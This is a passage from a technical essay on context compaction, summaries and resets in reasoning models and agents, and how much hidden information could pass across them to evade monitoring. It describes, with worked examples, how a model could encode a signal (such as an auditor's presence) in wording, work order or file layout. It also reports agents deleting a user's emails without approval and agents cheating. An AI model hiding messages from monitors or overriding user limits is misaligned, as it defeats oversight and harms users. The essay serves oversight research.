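The researchers then replaced the model's summaries with ones by Qwen3 4B-Instruct, the model that had written the summaries in the training data. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 2.9 points higher on AIME 2024 with Qwen's summaries than with its own. Afterwards it scored lower with Qwen's summaries, by 2.5 points on AIME 2024, 2.2 on AIME 2025 and 1.2 on AMC 2023, an easier competition. Reinforcement learning had made the model better at writing summaries for its own use. It had also made the model better at using them, since R1-Distill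 without this training did worse than the trained model when continuing from the trained model's summaries.

This pattern could come from a private code, from better judgement about which results to keep, or from a layout that the model has got used to. Yan and colleagues were not looking for hidden encodings and didn't try to separate these explanations. With outside summaries, the trained model still scored 48.4% on AIME 2024, so almost none of its gain depended on its own way of writing them. This puts a rough limit on how much a private code could have contributed, but only for information useful for mathematics, because an extra yes-or-no fact with no bearing on the answer would not show up in these scores.

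### The auditor's list, summarised

Suppose the reset in the auditor example comes after the second step, and the fresh prompt repeats the eight numbers but no longer mentions where they came from. The summary must include the running total, 83, and the numbers still to add: 18, 41, 6 and 22. If the model is to treat an auditor differently in the last step, the summary must also include the fact that an auditor is asking.

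A reasoning model can easily hide information in a summary it writes itself. "The first four numbers add up to 83" and "The total so far is 83" serve equally well, so a habit of using one of them for auditors is enough to carry a signal. The model that reads the summary in the next round has the same weights, and so the same habit. Unlike Delethink, self-summary lets the model choose its wording freely at a point when it can tell which text will be kept.

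An outside summariser breaks this particular code because it writes its own sentence about the total. The reasoning model's choice of phrase reaches the next round only if the summariser happens to copy it. But the reasoning model could also send a signal through the order in which it adds the numbers. It could start with the last four, which add up to 87, and leave 14, 27, 9 and 33 for the next round. The final total is 170 either way. Any competent summariser would include which half is done, because the next round can't continue without that information. If the model starts from the back whenever an auditor is asking, even a perfectly accurate summary passes on the message. The private convention of writing every total ten too high also survives, unless the summariser checks the sum before it passes on 93.

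A frozen copy of the reasoning model falls somewhere in between. It shares whatever conventions the model had when the developer made the copy, so it might recognise an old code and reproduce it. Training cannot teach the copy a new code, but it can teach the reasoning model which details the copy reliably keeps, and the model can then put a message in those details. These are inferences from the procedures, and Yan and colleagues' experiments do not test any of them.

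An outside summariser that can see the original prompt might also state that the list came from an auditor, which the reasoning model has learned not to do. The summary then carries the fact in plain words that a monitor can read.

### Compaction in deployed agents

Summaries of this kind are now routine in agents, models that work through long tasks by calling tools. When the context nears its limit, the software running the agent replaces the history with a shorter version, a step known as compaction. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), coding tools including Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Cursor mostly rely on some form of summary, usually once the context is 90–95% full. Cursor also trains its Composer model with its own summaries during reinforcement learning, so a commercial product already uses the arrangement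 from InftyThink+, in which training fits the summary's writer to its reader.

The two largest American developers document quite different versions of this method. Anthropic's *Compaction*, a guide to a beta feature whose version label is dated 12 January 2026, describes a summary in plain text. By default, summarising starts at 150,000 tokens. The model is instructed by default to write down anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", and the interface then ignores every message before the summary. The developer can replace that prompt, and can have the system pause once the summary exists, for example to add recent messages word for word. A monitor could read the summary during the pause. The model doing the task has to write the summary, so a developer who wanted a different model to write it would have to build their own compaction system.

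OpenAI's *Compaction* describes an encrypted item that carries "key prior state and reasoning" into the next context and is opaque and not meant for people to interpret. The new context can also keep items from the old one. *Compact conversation*, the reference page for the same function, uses GPT-6 Astra as its example model, so the design is still current.

Encryption keeps the application developer from reading the item, but presumably not OpenAI. OpenAI's guide does not specify whether the decrypted item is ordinary text or something only a model can use, which is the important difference for oversight. By Sheffield and colleagues' measure, text would leave the limit on unwritten reasoning unchanged, while a chain of unreadable memories would raise it. The item can also be long. In LoGic142's forum post *Compaction encrypted content too long 400 error*, a developer reports an encrypted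 string of 17.6 million characters, well over the 10.5 million limit. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, lists both companies' built-in compaction separately from compaction by summary in the manual for its testing software, and describes the built-in kind as producing a "provider-specific representation".

#### Whether earlier reasoning comes back

Before any compaction, the raw chain of thought can return in later turns. According to a cryptographer's 2026 blog post, *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, both companies' interfaces send the application an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning. The application sends it back with the next request, because the company's servers do not always store the conversation. Users of the chat products see only a summary of this reasoning. The post's experiments showed that models sometimes use the returned reasoning.

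The end of a turn therefore doesn't reset the context. The model may still have all of its earlier reasoning in the next turn, with any code in it intact, while the people running the application can't read it. Developers can limit this. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that clears reasoning from earlier turns, with the option of keeping the most recent. Anthropic's compaction also removes older reasoning, because it drops everything before the summary. With OpenAI's compaction, some reasoning carries over inside the encrypted item, and the guide doesn't specify whether the system condenses it first.

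### What agents lose, and what they recover

Each compaction adds a step that the user pays for. In Anthropic's worked example, the model reads 180,000 tokens to write a 3,500-token summary, and the bill includes both. The loss of ability is harder to measure. Salle and colleagues ran four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on three long tasks: reproducing machine-learning papers, rebuilding a program from its behaviour, and training a small model. They varied the method of compaction and the point at which it started, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens.

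Compacting earlier, and therefore more often, made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored 0.38 on reproducing papers when compaction started at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it started at 260,000 or later. Saving the whole history to a file before each summary, so that nothing was lost, didn't help any of the three models.

The choice of summariser mattered for some models. When the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4 fell from 0.59 to 0.43 on reproducing papers and GPT-5.3-Codex from 0.38 to 0.18, while Claude Opus 4.6 stayed within the margin of error. Salle and colleagues suggest that Opus's score may have held steady because Haiku comes from the same company. Removing the reasoning before the summary also took GPT-5.4 from 0.59 to 0.43 but left the other two unaffected. Each figure comes from three papers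 with two runs apiece, which is enough to show that an outside summariser can lower scores substantially but too little to estimate the usual drop.

Salle and colleagues think agents tolerate compaction so well because their work is on disk. After a summary, an agent can reread its files to find out where it was. This repeats work but recovers most of what the summary left out. Without such files, the loss can be nearly total. Salle and colleagues cite a test in which an agent built on GPT-5 with compaction scored 70.5 on a web-research benchmark but 0.1 on a task whose answer depended on almost every line of the input.

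The files make compaction less effective at restricting hidden information, because they also carry information forward, in the agent's own words, and no summariser rewrites them. A developer who wanted the summary to be the only link between two stretches of work would have to restrict the files too.

### Instructions lost in summaries

In early 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent running on OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and to do nothing until she approved. It deleted or archived hundreds of her emails. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, Yue said that the request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which "lost my original instruction". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* is also based on her report. When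 Yue asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it replied that it did and had broken it. That reply isn't strong evidence against her explanation, since her question had just restated the rule.

A controlled experiment makes the explanation plausible. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave an agent based on GPT-OSS 120B a similar inbox and a similar instruction, and compacted the context at 100,000 tokens. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of those 30 sessions, and in 75 of the 100. Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so the missing instruction was not the only problem.

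How often summaries lose instructions depends heavily on the setting. Wang and colleagues inserted single instructions into conversations of about 100,000 tokens, and the summaries kept only 17% of the instructions on average. At 10,000 tokens, they kept about 90% in one of the datasets. Most of the summarisers were open-weight models, and many of the conversations were assembled from unrelated ones, so the inserted instruction had little to do with the text around it. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that the next summary kept 81% of the users' instructions. Summaries dropped 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

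The losses also add up. The program-rebuilding task came with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. The first summary left out about one of them on average, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth nearly all, even though the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist. Each summary drew on the one before, and nothing restored a lost rule. The missing rules did not explain the cheating, because the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction.

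In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents from seven developers a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. None broke the rule while it was in the context. After the context was summarised once, under a deliberately tight word limit, they broke it 30% of the time. To test whether the summarising model or the acting model was at fault, Chen had three models continue from each other's summaries. With summaries by the Chinese model GLM, every agent broke the rules in 7–13% of cases. With summaries by DeepSeek or Claude, the rate was 33–93%, and GLM itself broke the rules 53% of the time when it worked from DeepSeek's summary.

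The same selection applies to hidden information. A summariser that drops a rule because the next step doesn't require it will probably also drop a stray remark about an auditor. A hidden message is most likely to survive when it is part of something the task requires, such as the choice of which half of the list to add first.

Developers can protect the instructions and still use a summary. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, which the software kept out of compaction, or when the software re-inserted the rule after every summary, which took about 47 tokens. Wang and colleagues had a separate step extract the user's constraints and attach them to the summary, which preserved over 90% of them. Asking the summariser to take special care was much less effective. Copying the user's text word for word also gives the model no way to hide a code in it, because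 the model chooses none of the words. If the reasoning model writes the list of constraints itself, that list is one more text crossing the reset in which it could hide a code.

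## How much a limited state can hold

Delethink carries about 4,000 tokens across a reset, and the summaries in InftyThink+'s training data are at most 1,000 tokens long. A limit like this caps how much information, hidden or visible, can pass from earlier steps to later ones. The cap is easy to calculate, but it is a weak safeguard against hidden messages, which can be tiny, and it seriously constrains some legitimate work.

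### The ceiling

With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^m$ different texts of $m$ tokens. Choosing one out of $N$ possibilities conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits, so a carried state of $m$ tokens holds at most

$$\log_2 V^m = m \log_2 V \text{ bits.}$$

For a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, a common size for current models, $\log_2 V$ is 17.2. A carryover of 4,096 tokens holds at most 4,096 × 17.2 ≈ 70,000 bits, or just under 9 kilobytes. A summary of 1,024 tokens holds at most 17,600 bits. The hundred tokens that Delethink keeps from the first chunk add at most another 1,700 bits. The question also stays in the context after every reset, but the model can't hide anything in it because the model didn't write it.

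This formula counts tokens, so it applies only if nothing except tokens gets across. A vector can hold much more information than a token. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an internal state made of 1,000 32-bit numbers. That is 32,000 bits, nearly half the ceiling for the whole 4,096-token carryover, and a key-value cache stores vectors for every token at every layer. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) proves that a model that runs its layers $L$ times for each token and keeps the cached results of every run can do the same computation with a context window shorter by a factor of $L$. The cache holds what the missing tokens would have held. Unless the system clears the cache, the number of tokens is a poor measure of how much information gets through.

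### How much of it can stay hidden

A carryover that used all 70,000 bits would look like tokens drawn at random, and any reader would notice. To go unnoticed, the text has to read naturally and contain what the task requires. Once its visible meaning is fixed, only the choice of wording can carry a hidden message. If $N$ natural texts express the same meaning, that choice can carry at most $\log_2 N$ bits.

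Natural texts are not all equally likely, and a reader might notice a model that keeps choosing rare phrasings. Entropy, written $H$, takes this into account. It is the average number of bits that it takes to record a choice whose probabilities are known. Since the text determines its visible meaning,

$$H(\text{text}) = H(\text{meaning}) + H(\text{text} \mid \text{meaning}) \leq m \log_2 V.$$

The last term before the inequality is how much hidden information the wording can carry while each phrase still appears as often as it normally would. A choice between two equally common phrases contributes one bit. If one of the two phrases normally appears only 10% of the time, the choice contributes 0.47 bits.

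Suppose, as an illustration, that ordinary reasoning text offers one free choice between two equally likely options every 20 tokens. The true rate would depend on the model, the subject and how closely someone reads. At this rate, the 4,096-token carryover could hold about 205 hidden bits, or 0.3% of its ceiling, and the 1,024-token summary about 51. With one choice every 100 tokens, the figures drop to 41 and 10, and a paraphraser would lower them further.

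That is still a lot compared with what a harmful plan might need. One bit can record that an auditor is asking. If training had left a model with eight harmful courses of action, three bits could specify one of them, and ten more could specify when to start within the next thousand steps. The total is 14 bits, or 280 tokens at the assumed rate. The message can be this short because the same weights are used before and after the reset and already contain the details, so the message only has to identify them.

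A plan that the model worked out during the task would be harder to hide, because the message would have to spell it out. Suppose the plan takes 500 tokens at 3 bits each. (The 3-bit figure is also an assumption, and is far below 17.2 because ordinary text is predictable.) The plan then amounts to 1,500 bits, about seven times what the carryover could hide. A length limit might therefore stop a new, detailed plan but not a signal to start a familiar one. To exclude even a single yes-or-no fact at the assumed hiding rate, a developer would have to cut the carryover to fewer than 20 tokens, which would leave the model with almost nothing to work from on most long tasks.

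A model can also signal through the order of its work, as in the auditor example. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight numbers to add before the reset, so that choice can carry 6.1 bits, and even an accurate summary has to pass it on. The order in which the summary lists the four remaining numbers can carry up to 4.6 more bits, unless the summariser sorts them.

### The same ceiling on honest memory

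Suppose that a model looks up $k$ independent facts before a reset, each with $D$ equally likely values, and has to report all of them afterwards. There are $D^k$ possible combinations. A carried state of $B$ bits has at most $2^B$ forms. If $2^B$ is smaller than $D^k$, some combinations must lead to the same state, and the model has no way to tell them apart when it continues. Jelassi and colleagues used this argument to prove a limit on recurrent models, which squeeze everything they have read into a state of fixed size. In the notation used here, the probability of an error is greater than

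$$1 - \frac{2^B}{D^k}.$$

A memory that is more than one bit too small therefore fails more than half the time.

A seven-digit telephone number takes 23.3 bits, so at most about 3,000 of them would fit within the 70,000-bit limit. If each number is written normally, with one token per digit and one as a separator, 4,096 tokens can hold 512 numbers, with no space for names or reasoning.

Needing only one of the facts later doesn't much reduce what the model has to carry if it can't tell in advance which one. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, imagine two people. One reads a list and sends a message to the other, who must answer a question about one entry. Because the sender doesn't know the question, the message has to cover the entire list. Thinking longer doesn't help the receiver, who has only the message and the question to work from. The theorem concerns recurrent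 models, but a context reset divides the work in the same way, with the carried state as the message. The limit applies to all facts except those in the original question, which the system supplies again after each reset.

Some tasks need this kind of memory even though they don't look like recall. One example is deciding whether a network of $n$ points is a tree, meaning that exactly one path joins any two points. The answer is only yes or no, but Wen and colleagues proved that a recurrent model needs memory proportional to $n$ to find it. In their experiments, small recurrent models that wrote out a chain of thought got worse quickly as the networks grew from 16 points to 64.

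The capacity formula gives the most that a state could hold, but trained models may hold much less. Jelassi and colleagues tested whether models could look up a number in a telephone book placed in their context. The recurrent Mamba models did much worse than Pythia transformers of similar size, although Mamba was better at predicting ordinary text.

### Long computations in little space

Limiting the size of the state does not limit how long a model can reason. A state of 70,000 bits can take $2^{70{,}000}$ values, and a process that counted through them would run longer than any practical computation. Complexity theory therefore treats time, the number of steps, separately from space, the amount of memory in use at once. Its standard model is the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape.

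In *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, Williams (2025) proved that a computation of $t$ steps on a Turing machine with several tapes needs only about $\sqrt{t \log t}$ space. Leaving constant factors aside, a trillion steps would fit into roughly 6 million tape cells, compared with 25 billion under the previous general bound, from the 1970s. The method saves space by recomputing intermediate results many times, so it can take far longer than the original computation.

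The connection to language models is exact, at least in theory. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) proves that transformers in which each new token depends only on the last $s$ tokens can solve exactly the yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve in space proportional to $s$, provided that $s$ is at least the length of the input. A Turing machine can simulate such a transformer by storing the latest $s$ tokens and calculating the next one. To simulate a Turing machine, the transformer uses its window as a queue. It reads the oldest token and writes an updated version at the end, cycling through the whole tape repeatedly. This takes on the order of $s$ tokens for each step of the machine. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduces that to $s^c$, where $c$ can be made arbitrarily small if the model has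 enough layers and attention heads.

#### PENCIL

Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, avoid this overhead by letting the model erase its scratch work. The model writes three special markers: one before a piece of intermediate reasoning, one between the reasoning and its result, and one after the result. As soon as it writes the last marker, the system applies the rule

$$C\,\langle\, T \mid A \,\rangle \;\Rightarrow\; C\,A,$$

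where $C$ is the earlier context, $T$ the reasoning, $A$ the result, and the three symbols around $T$ and $A$ stand for the markers. The rule can be nested, so the model can open a new piece of reasoning inside another one. After each deletion, the system recomputes the cache for $A$. It can keep the cache for $C$, because the network processed $C$ before $T$ existed. Nothing about $T$ survives in the cache, then, and whatever passes on has to be in the text of $A$.

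The main theorem is that for any Turing machine there is a transformer of fixed size that reproduces the machine's output under this rule. If the machine takes $T$ steps and uses $S$ cells of tape (here $T$ is a number, not a text), the model writes on the order of $T$ tokens and its context never grows beyond the order of $S$. A model that condensed its context after every token would spend most of its computation on rewriting, so in the proof it waits until the text is more than twice as long as the state it must keep. This limits both the context length and the total work. With a context that grows polynomially with the input, such a model can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class solvable with polynomial memory. An ordinary chain of thought in the same context can solve only the problems in P, the class solvable in polynomial time, which most theorists believe to be smaller.

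The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. It also assumes a simplified transformer in which attention goes entirely to the highest-scoring positions and divides equally between ties, there is no layer normalisation (the rescaling step that real models use), and the model always writes its most probable token. The numbers inside the network need more digits of precision as the text gets longer, which Li and Wang's construction does not require. A real model that miscopies one symbol of its state has no earlier text to check it against.

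The experiments used small transformers trained on step-by-step solutions produced by a conventional program, with the markers already in place. SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. QBF is a harder version in which the formula must hold for every value of some variables. In Einstein's puzzle, the solver works out from clues who lives in which of five houses.

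| Problem | Longest context without erasing (tokens) | Longest context with erasing (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, 10 variables | 13,804 | 2,507 |
| QBF, 10 variables | 151,661 | 649 |
| Einstein's puzzle, 5 × 5 | 151,192 | 3,335 |

A model of 25 million parameters with a 2,048-token window solved 97% of the five-house puzzles with erasing and 25% without. The comparison puts ordinary reasoning at a disadvantage, because most of its text could not fit in the window. But it shows that a model can learn to keep what matters when given examples of what to keep.

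The theory is a warning for oversight because a small carried state doesn't force a model to think less, and the same would hold for a hidden state. In principle, a model could use 205 hidden bits as the working memory for a very long computation, although it would have to update them at every reset while keeping them hidden in innocent-looking text.

### Short results and large live states

Whether a model can complete a task under a tight limit depends on the task's live state, the information that later steps still need at a given moment. The size of the live state has little to do with how much the model writes. Without erasing, the QBF solutions were eleven times as long as the SAT solutions, but with erasing, the longest QBF context was only a quarter as long as the longest SAT context. In the auditor example, the live state is a running total and the numbers still to add. It would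 stay small even for a list of thousands if the prompt supplied the list again and the model only had to record the total and its place in the list.

A model needs a large live state when many separate results stay relevant until the end, as when it compares dozens of documents or changes a program in which every part depends on the others. Large crosswords, where resets lowered scores, also require a large live state, though one far below the theoretical ceiling.

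Some tasks fall between these extremes because missing results can be worked out again from the prompt. The model can still reach the correct answer, but it takes longer, sometimes much longer. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (Sung, Hartmann and Zhou, 2026) studies the knapsack problem, in which the solver picks the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The usual recursive method runs into the same smaller problems repeatedly. PENCIL erases their solutions along with the rest of its scratch work, so it has to solve them again each time, and in the worst case the number of steps grows exponentially.

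### Files and tools as restored memory

Sung and colleagues gave PENCIL a table outside the context that it could read and write. With ten items to choose from, the table halved the time per problem, and it doubled the accuracy of their smallest model when the window was 256 tokens. It saved no time on problems with little or no repeated work. With fewer than seven items, reading and writing the table made solutions slower, and on a shortest-path problem without repeated work, solutions took about three times as long. On the smallest graphs in that problem, the larger of the two models tested was still more accurate with the table. In another test, a model of 3 million parameters had to guess the stored values instead of reading them, and its accuracy with ten items fell from 91.8% to 63.8%.

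Theory also suggests that a model can exceed this limit only by using outside storage. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, proved that no method of managing a single context, including summaries, can solve more problems than a Turing machine with the same amount of space. Their design exceeds that limit by pausing a context, storing it outside the window and restoring it later. Wen and colleagues similarly found that recurrent models became almost perfect at recognising whether a graph is a tree once they could search the original input with a tool.

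Such a store undoes the restriction on how much hidden information the model can carry forward. A one-megabyte file holds 8 million bits, more than a hundred times the ceiling of the 4,096-token carryover. The model can still read only one context window's worth at a time, but it chooses which part to read, so it no longer has to fit a hidden message into the carryover at every reset between writing and reading it. The model can also convey information through where it stores a value. Putting a harmless value in one of 1,024 free slots conveys ten bits through the choice of slot, and file names and the order of entries can carry information in a similar way. Coding agents that reread their own files after each compaction already use such a store.

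The knapsack table suggests a stricter arrangement. The problem determines the correct value of every entry, so a conventional program could recompute the table and reject anything that doesn't match. If the software also fixed the position of each value and the order in which the model writes them, a model that filled in the table correctly would have no free choices in which to hide a message. Sung and colleagues built their table to save computation and didn't test it for this purpose. The free-form notes that agents rely on for most real work have no single correct wording to check against.

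## Answering from the reasoning without seeing the question

Delethink and InftyThink both repeat the question after every reset, so a model can reread a fact there and doesn't need a code to carry it forward. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) deletes the question before the model answers, so the model has to answer from its chain of thought alone. Delethink is also described as Markovian, but it does almost the opposite, keeping the question and deleting the reasoning. The results below come from the version of the paper revised for a conference in 2026.

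### How the training works

One model, Llama 3.1 8B in the main experiments, plays two roles. It reads the question $q$ and writes reasoning $r$ up to a fixed length. The system then starts a new context that contains only $r$, and the same model predicts the answer $a$ from it. The probability of a given chain of thought and answer therefore splits into two factors:

$$p(r, a \mid q) = u_\theta(r \mid q)\;\pi_\theta(a \mid r).$$

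Here $u_\theta$ is the model when it writes the reasoning, $\pi_\theta$ is the model when it answers, and $\theta$ is their shared weights. In ordinary reasoning, the second factor would be $\pi_\theta(a \mid q, r)$. In this setup, the model processes $r$ again without the question, so cached results that depend on the question do not reach the answer either.

Training requires questions with known answers. A frozen copy of the original model writes its own reasoning $r'$ for the same question and predicts the answer from that, with probability $\pi'(a \mid r')$. The reward is the difference

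$$R = \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid r) - \ln \pi'(a \mid r').$$

If the trained model gives the correct answer a probability of 60% after reading its reasoning, and the frozen copy gives it 5%, the reward is $\ln 12$, or about 2.5. The formula has no term for whether the reasoning is correct or easy to read.

As in Delethink's training, the model makes several attempts at each question, and the procedure standardises their rewards and makes the better attempts more likely. The procedure also adjusts the weights directly so that the model gives the correct answer a higher probability when it reads each chain. Because training improves the writer and the reader together, a private code could develop between them.

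Viteri and colleagues rely on a length cap and a penalty to prevent this. The cap matters most in an experiment with Wikipedia articles, where the model reads 200 tokens, writes at most 50 tokens of reasoning, and predicts the next 100 tokens from those 50, so the reasoning has no room for a copy of the text. On ordinary questions the answer is shorter than the cap, so the model could write it down without reasoning first. Viteri and colleagues argue that it can't do this on hard questions, because it can't work out the answer in the forward passes it spends reading the question.

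The penalty for departing from what the original model would have written in its reasoning is 0.1 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This penalty is large for gibberish but small for a small code. If the original model would use either of two phrases with equal probability, and a hidden fact determines which one the trained model uses, the divergence rises by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and the penalty by 0.07, on a scale where the rewards have a standard deviation of 1. At the rate assumed earlier, one free choice every 20 tokens, a chain of 150 tokens could hide seven bits with a penalty of about 0.5.

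### Accuracy with and without the question

For comparison, Viteri and colleagues trained a second model the same way but let it see the question when it answered. GSM8K and SVAMP contain school-level word problems, ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The arithmetic problems are sums of fifteen numbers. Accuracies are in per cent.

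| Task | Cap on reasoning (tokens) | Before training | Trained, question removed | Trained, question kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 100 | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 50 | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| Arithmetic | 150 | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| MMLU | 150 | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 |
| SVAMP | 50 | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 |
| Mean | | 19.2 | 66.6 | 70.2 |

The mean gap of 3.6 points comes almost entirely from GSM8K and MMLU. Removing the question lowers the score by 6.2 points on GSM8K and 13.2 on MMLU, where the margins of error are only two to three points. On ARC-Challenge, arithmetic and SVAMP, the two trained models are within 1.3 points of each other, which is less than the statistical uncertainty. The large gains over the untrained model are less informative, because that model probably struggled with the format as well as the questions. It scored 21.4% on MMLU, below the 25% that guessing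 among four options would give.

Viteri and colleagues don't explain the loss on MMLU. The token cap can't be the whole reason, because a model that knew the answer could write it in a few tokens. The training method seems to account for part of it. A variant labelled "Unnorm", apparently the same training without normalised rewards, reached 62.8% on MMLU. A variant that left out the direct adjustment of the answerer reached 62.2% on GSM8K, almost as high as the model that kept the question, but only 46.6% on MMLU. These are the best results among several variants, while the unrestricted model wasn't selected this way, so they probably understate how much accuracy is lost by hiding the question.

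The smaller Qwen3 4B improved from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K and from 31.8% to 60.5% on MMLU, but only from 0.0% to 0.5% on the sums that Llama had mastered. Viteri and colleagues don't report results for a version of Qwen that could still see the question when answering, so we can't tell how much the restriction reduced its accuracy.

The chains in these experiments are at most 150 tokens long, but reasoning models now routinely write thousands, and the experiments don't measure the loss at that length. The answers were also short. If the answer were an edited version of a long contract, the reasoning would have to contain every clause that the answer should keep.

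### Damaging the reasoning

Text is load-bearing if altering it changes the answer. To test whether the reasoning was load-bearing, Viteri and colleagues damaged it in five ways: deleting tokens, replacing characters, replacing digits, cutting text from the beginning, and cutting text from the end. They varied the damage from 20% to 100% and compared how much each model's performance fell. The unrestricted model could still see the intact question.

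In the Wikipedia experiment, damage hurt the restricted model more than the unrestricted one, and the difference grew with severity. At 100% severity, the log-probability of the true continuation fell by 0.98 more for the restricted model, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. On the question-answering tasks, the restricted model also lost more accuracy than the unrestricted one. The average difference was 25.0 points on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU.

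On arithmetic, the model that couldn't see the question lost 1.5 points less than the unrestricted model. Both started at about 98%, and each lost roughly half of its correct answers when a fifth of the characters in its reasoning were replaced. Viteri and colleagues suggest that the conflict between an intact question and a garbled calculation may have confused the unrestricted model. Another possible reason is that fifteen numbers are hard to add without written totals, so the unrestricted model already depended on its text and removing the question could hardly make it more dependent.

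Some of the extra sensitivity on the other tasks is unavoidable, since the restricted model has only the reasoning to work from. The test also can't distinguish plain reasoning from a code, because deleting tokens or scrambling characters destroys both. Paraphrasing the reasoning, as Liu and colleagues did in their tests, would have preserved the plain meaning and broken at least the codes that depend on wording, but Viteri and colleagues did not try it.

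### Giving the reasoning to other models

Viteri and colleagues tested whether other models could use the reasoning. At successive stages of training, they gave Llama's chains of thought for GSM8K to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, and measured how much probability each model assigned to the correct answer. These probabilities rose along with Llama's own. In the Wikipedia experiment, Mistral's reasoning also became more useful to Llama. The researchers think GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, could not decode sophisticated steganography, and they conclude that the trained models reason in natural language and not in a private code.

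The result shows that the text contains something useful in plain language, but in many cases that could be just the answer. In one published example, Llama adds fifteen numbers step by step and writes "The answer is 761." In an example from GSM8K, it calculates that one frog weighs 108 pounds more than another and ends by stating this. GPT-2 can assign a high probability to 108 by copying it, without following the calculation or using anything else in the text.

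Transfer can also be incomplete. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* describes a model trained to track coin flips using code words, two for heads and two for tails. Reading its own reasoning raised this model's accuracy by 52 points. A second model, which had learned only one code word for each side, gained 37 points from the same text. Anyone who checked only whether the second model benefited would have missed the code. Viteri and colleagues found that other models' scores rose together with Llama's, but they did not test whether Llama benefited more from the text than an equally capable outside model would.

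Even complete transfer doesn't guarantee that a reader learns the real reason for an answer. Another experiment in the same paper used loan applications to a bank that always rejected English applicants and always accepted Welsh ones. The researchers trained a model to summarise each application and then decide from the summary alone. They rewarded a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants, and penalised any mention of nationality. The model matched the biased decisions about 90% of the time, whereas comparing income with expenses would have matched 70%. An untrained copy predicted the decisions from the summaries just as well. When asked to name the applicant's nationality from the summary, both models were right less than half the time. The summaries would therefore pass a test of transfer but give a human reader a false impression of why the bank refused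 a loan.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, found that faithful paraphrases can transmit a model's preferences even when their meaning doesn't express them. They told a model to love a certain animal, had it paraphrase unrelated texts, and trained a second model on the paraphrases. The second model's preference for that animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, and it rose even when the texts expressed dislike of the animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes this kind of transmission to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Viteri and colleagues also used LoRA, so even if that explanation is right, the effect could occur in their models. But Gisler's second model trained on a whole collection of texts, and picking up a hidden message from a single chain of thought is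 a different and probably harder task.

The forum post *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* outlined a direct test in which the experimenter puts information that helps with a later task into the first prompt, removes that prompt, and measures whether the model still has an advantage on the task. If it does, and the reasoning doesn't mention the information, the text must be conveying it in some other way.

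### Sufficient reasoning can still be unfaithful

Viteri and colleagues claim only that the reasoning is sufficient, meaning that the model can answer from it without seeing the question. They do not claim that it is faithful, which would mean that it reflects how the model actually arrived at the answer. They concede that a model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a chain of thought that happens to be correct. They think the penalty and the length cap make this unlikely, but they have not yet had people study the chains directly.

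The abstract of an earlier version, *Markovian Agents for Informative Language Modeling*, made the stronger claim that if the model can predict the later text, it "must have used the CoT to understand its context". That is true of the answering model, which sees only the CoT, but the model that writes the CoT also sees the question and may have understood or even answered it before writing.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, divide faithfulness into three conditions. Reasoning is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer. It is complete if the question adds nothing about the answer once the reasoning is known, and necessary if changing the reasoning changes the answer. In symbols, completeness means

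$$I(q; a \mid r) \approx 0,$$

where $I$ is the information that $q$ and $a$ still share when $r$ is known. Deleting the question makes this exactly zero, since $r$ is the answerer's only source. But $r$ here means the literal text, so a code hidden in the wording counts as part of it. And all three conditions concern the step from the reasoning to the answer. A model that decides first and justifies afterwards can meet every one of them.

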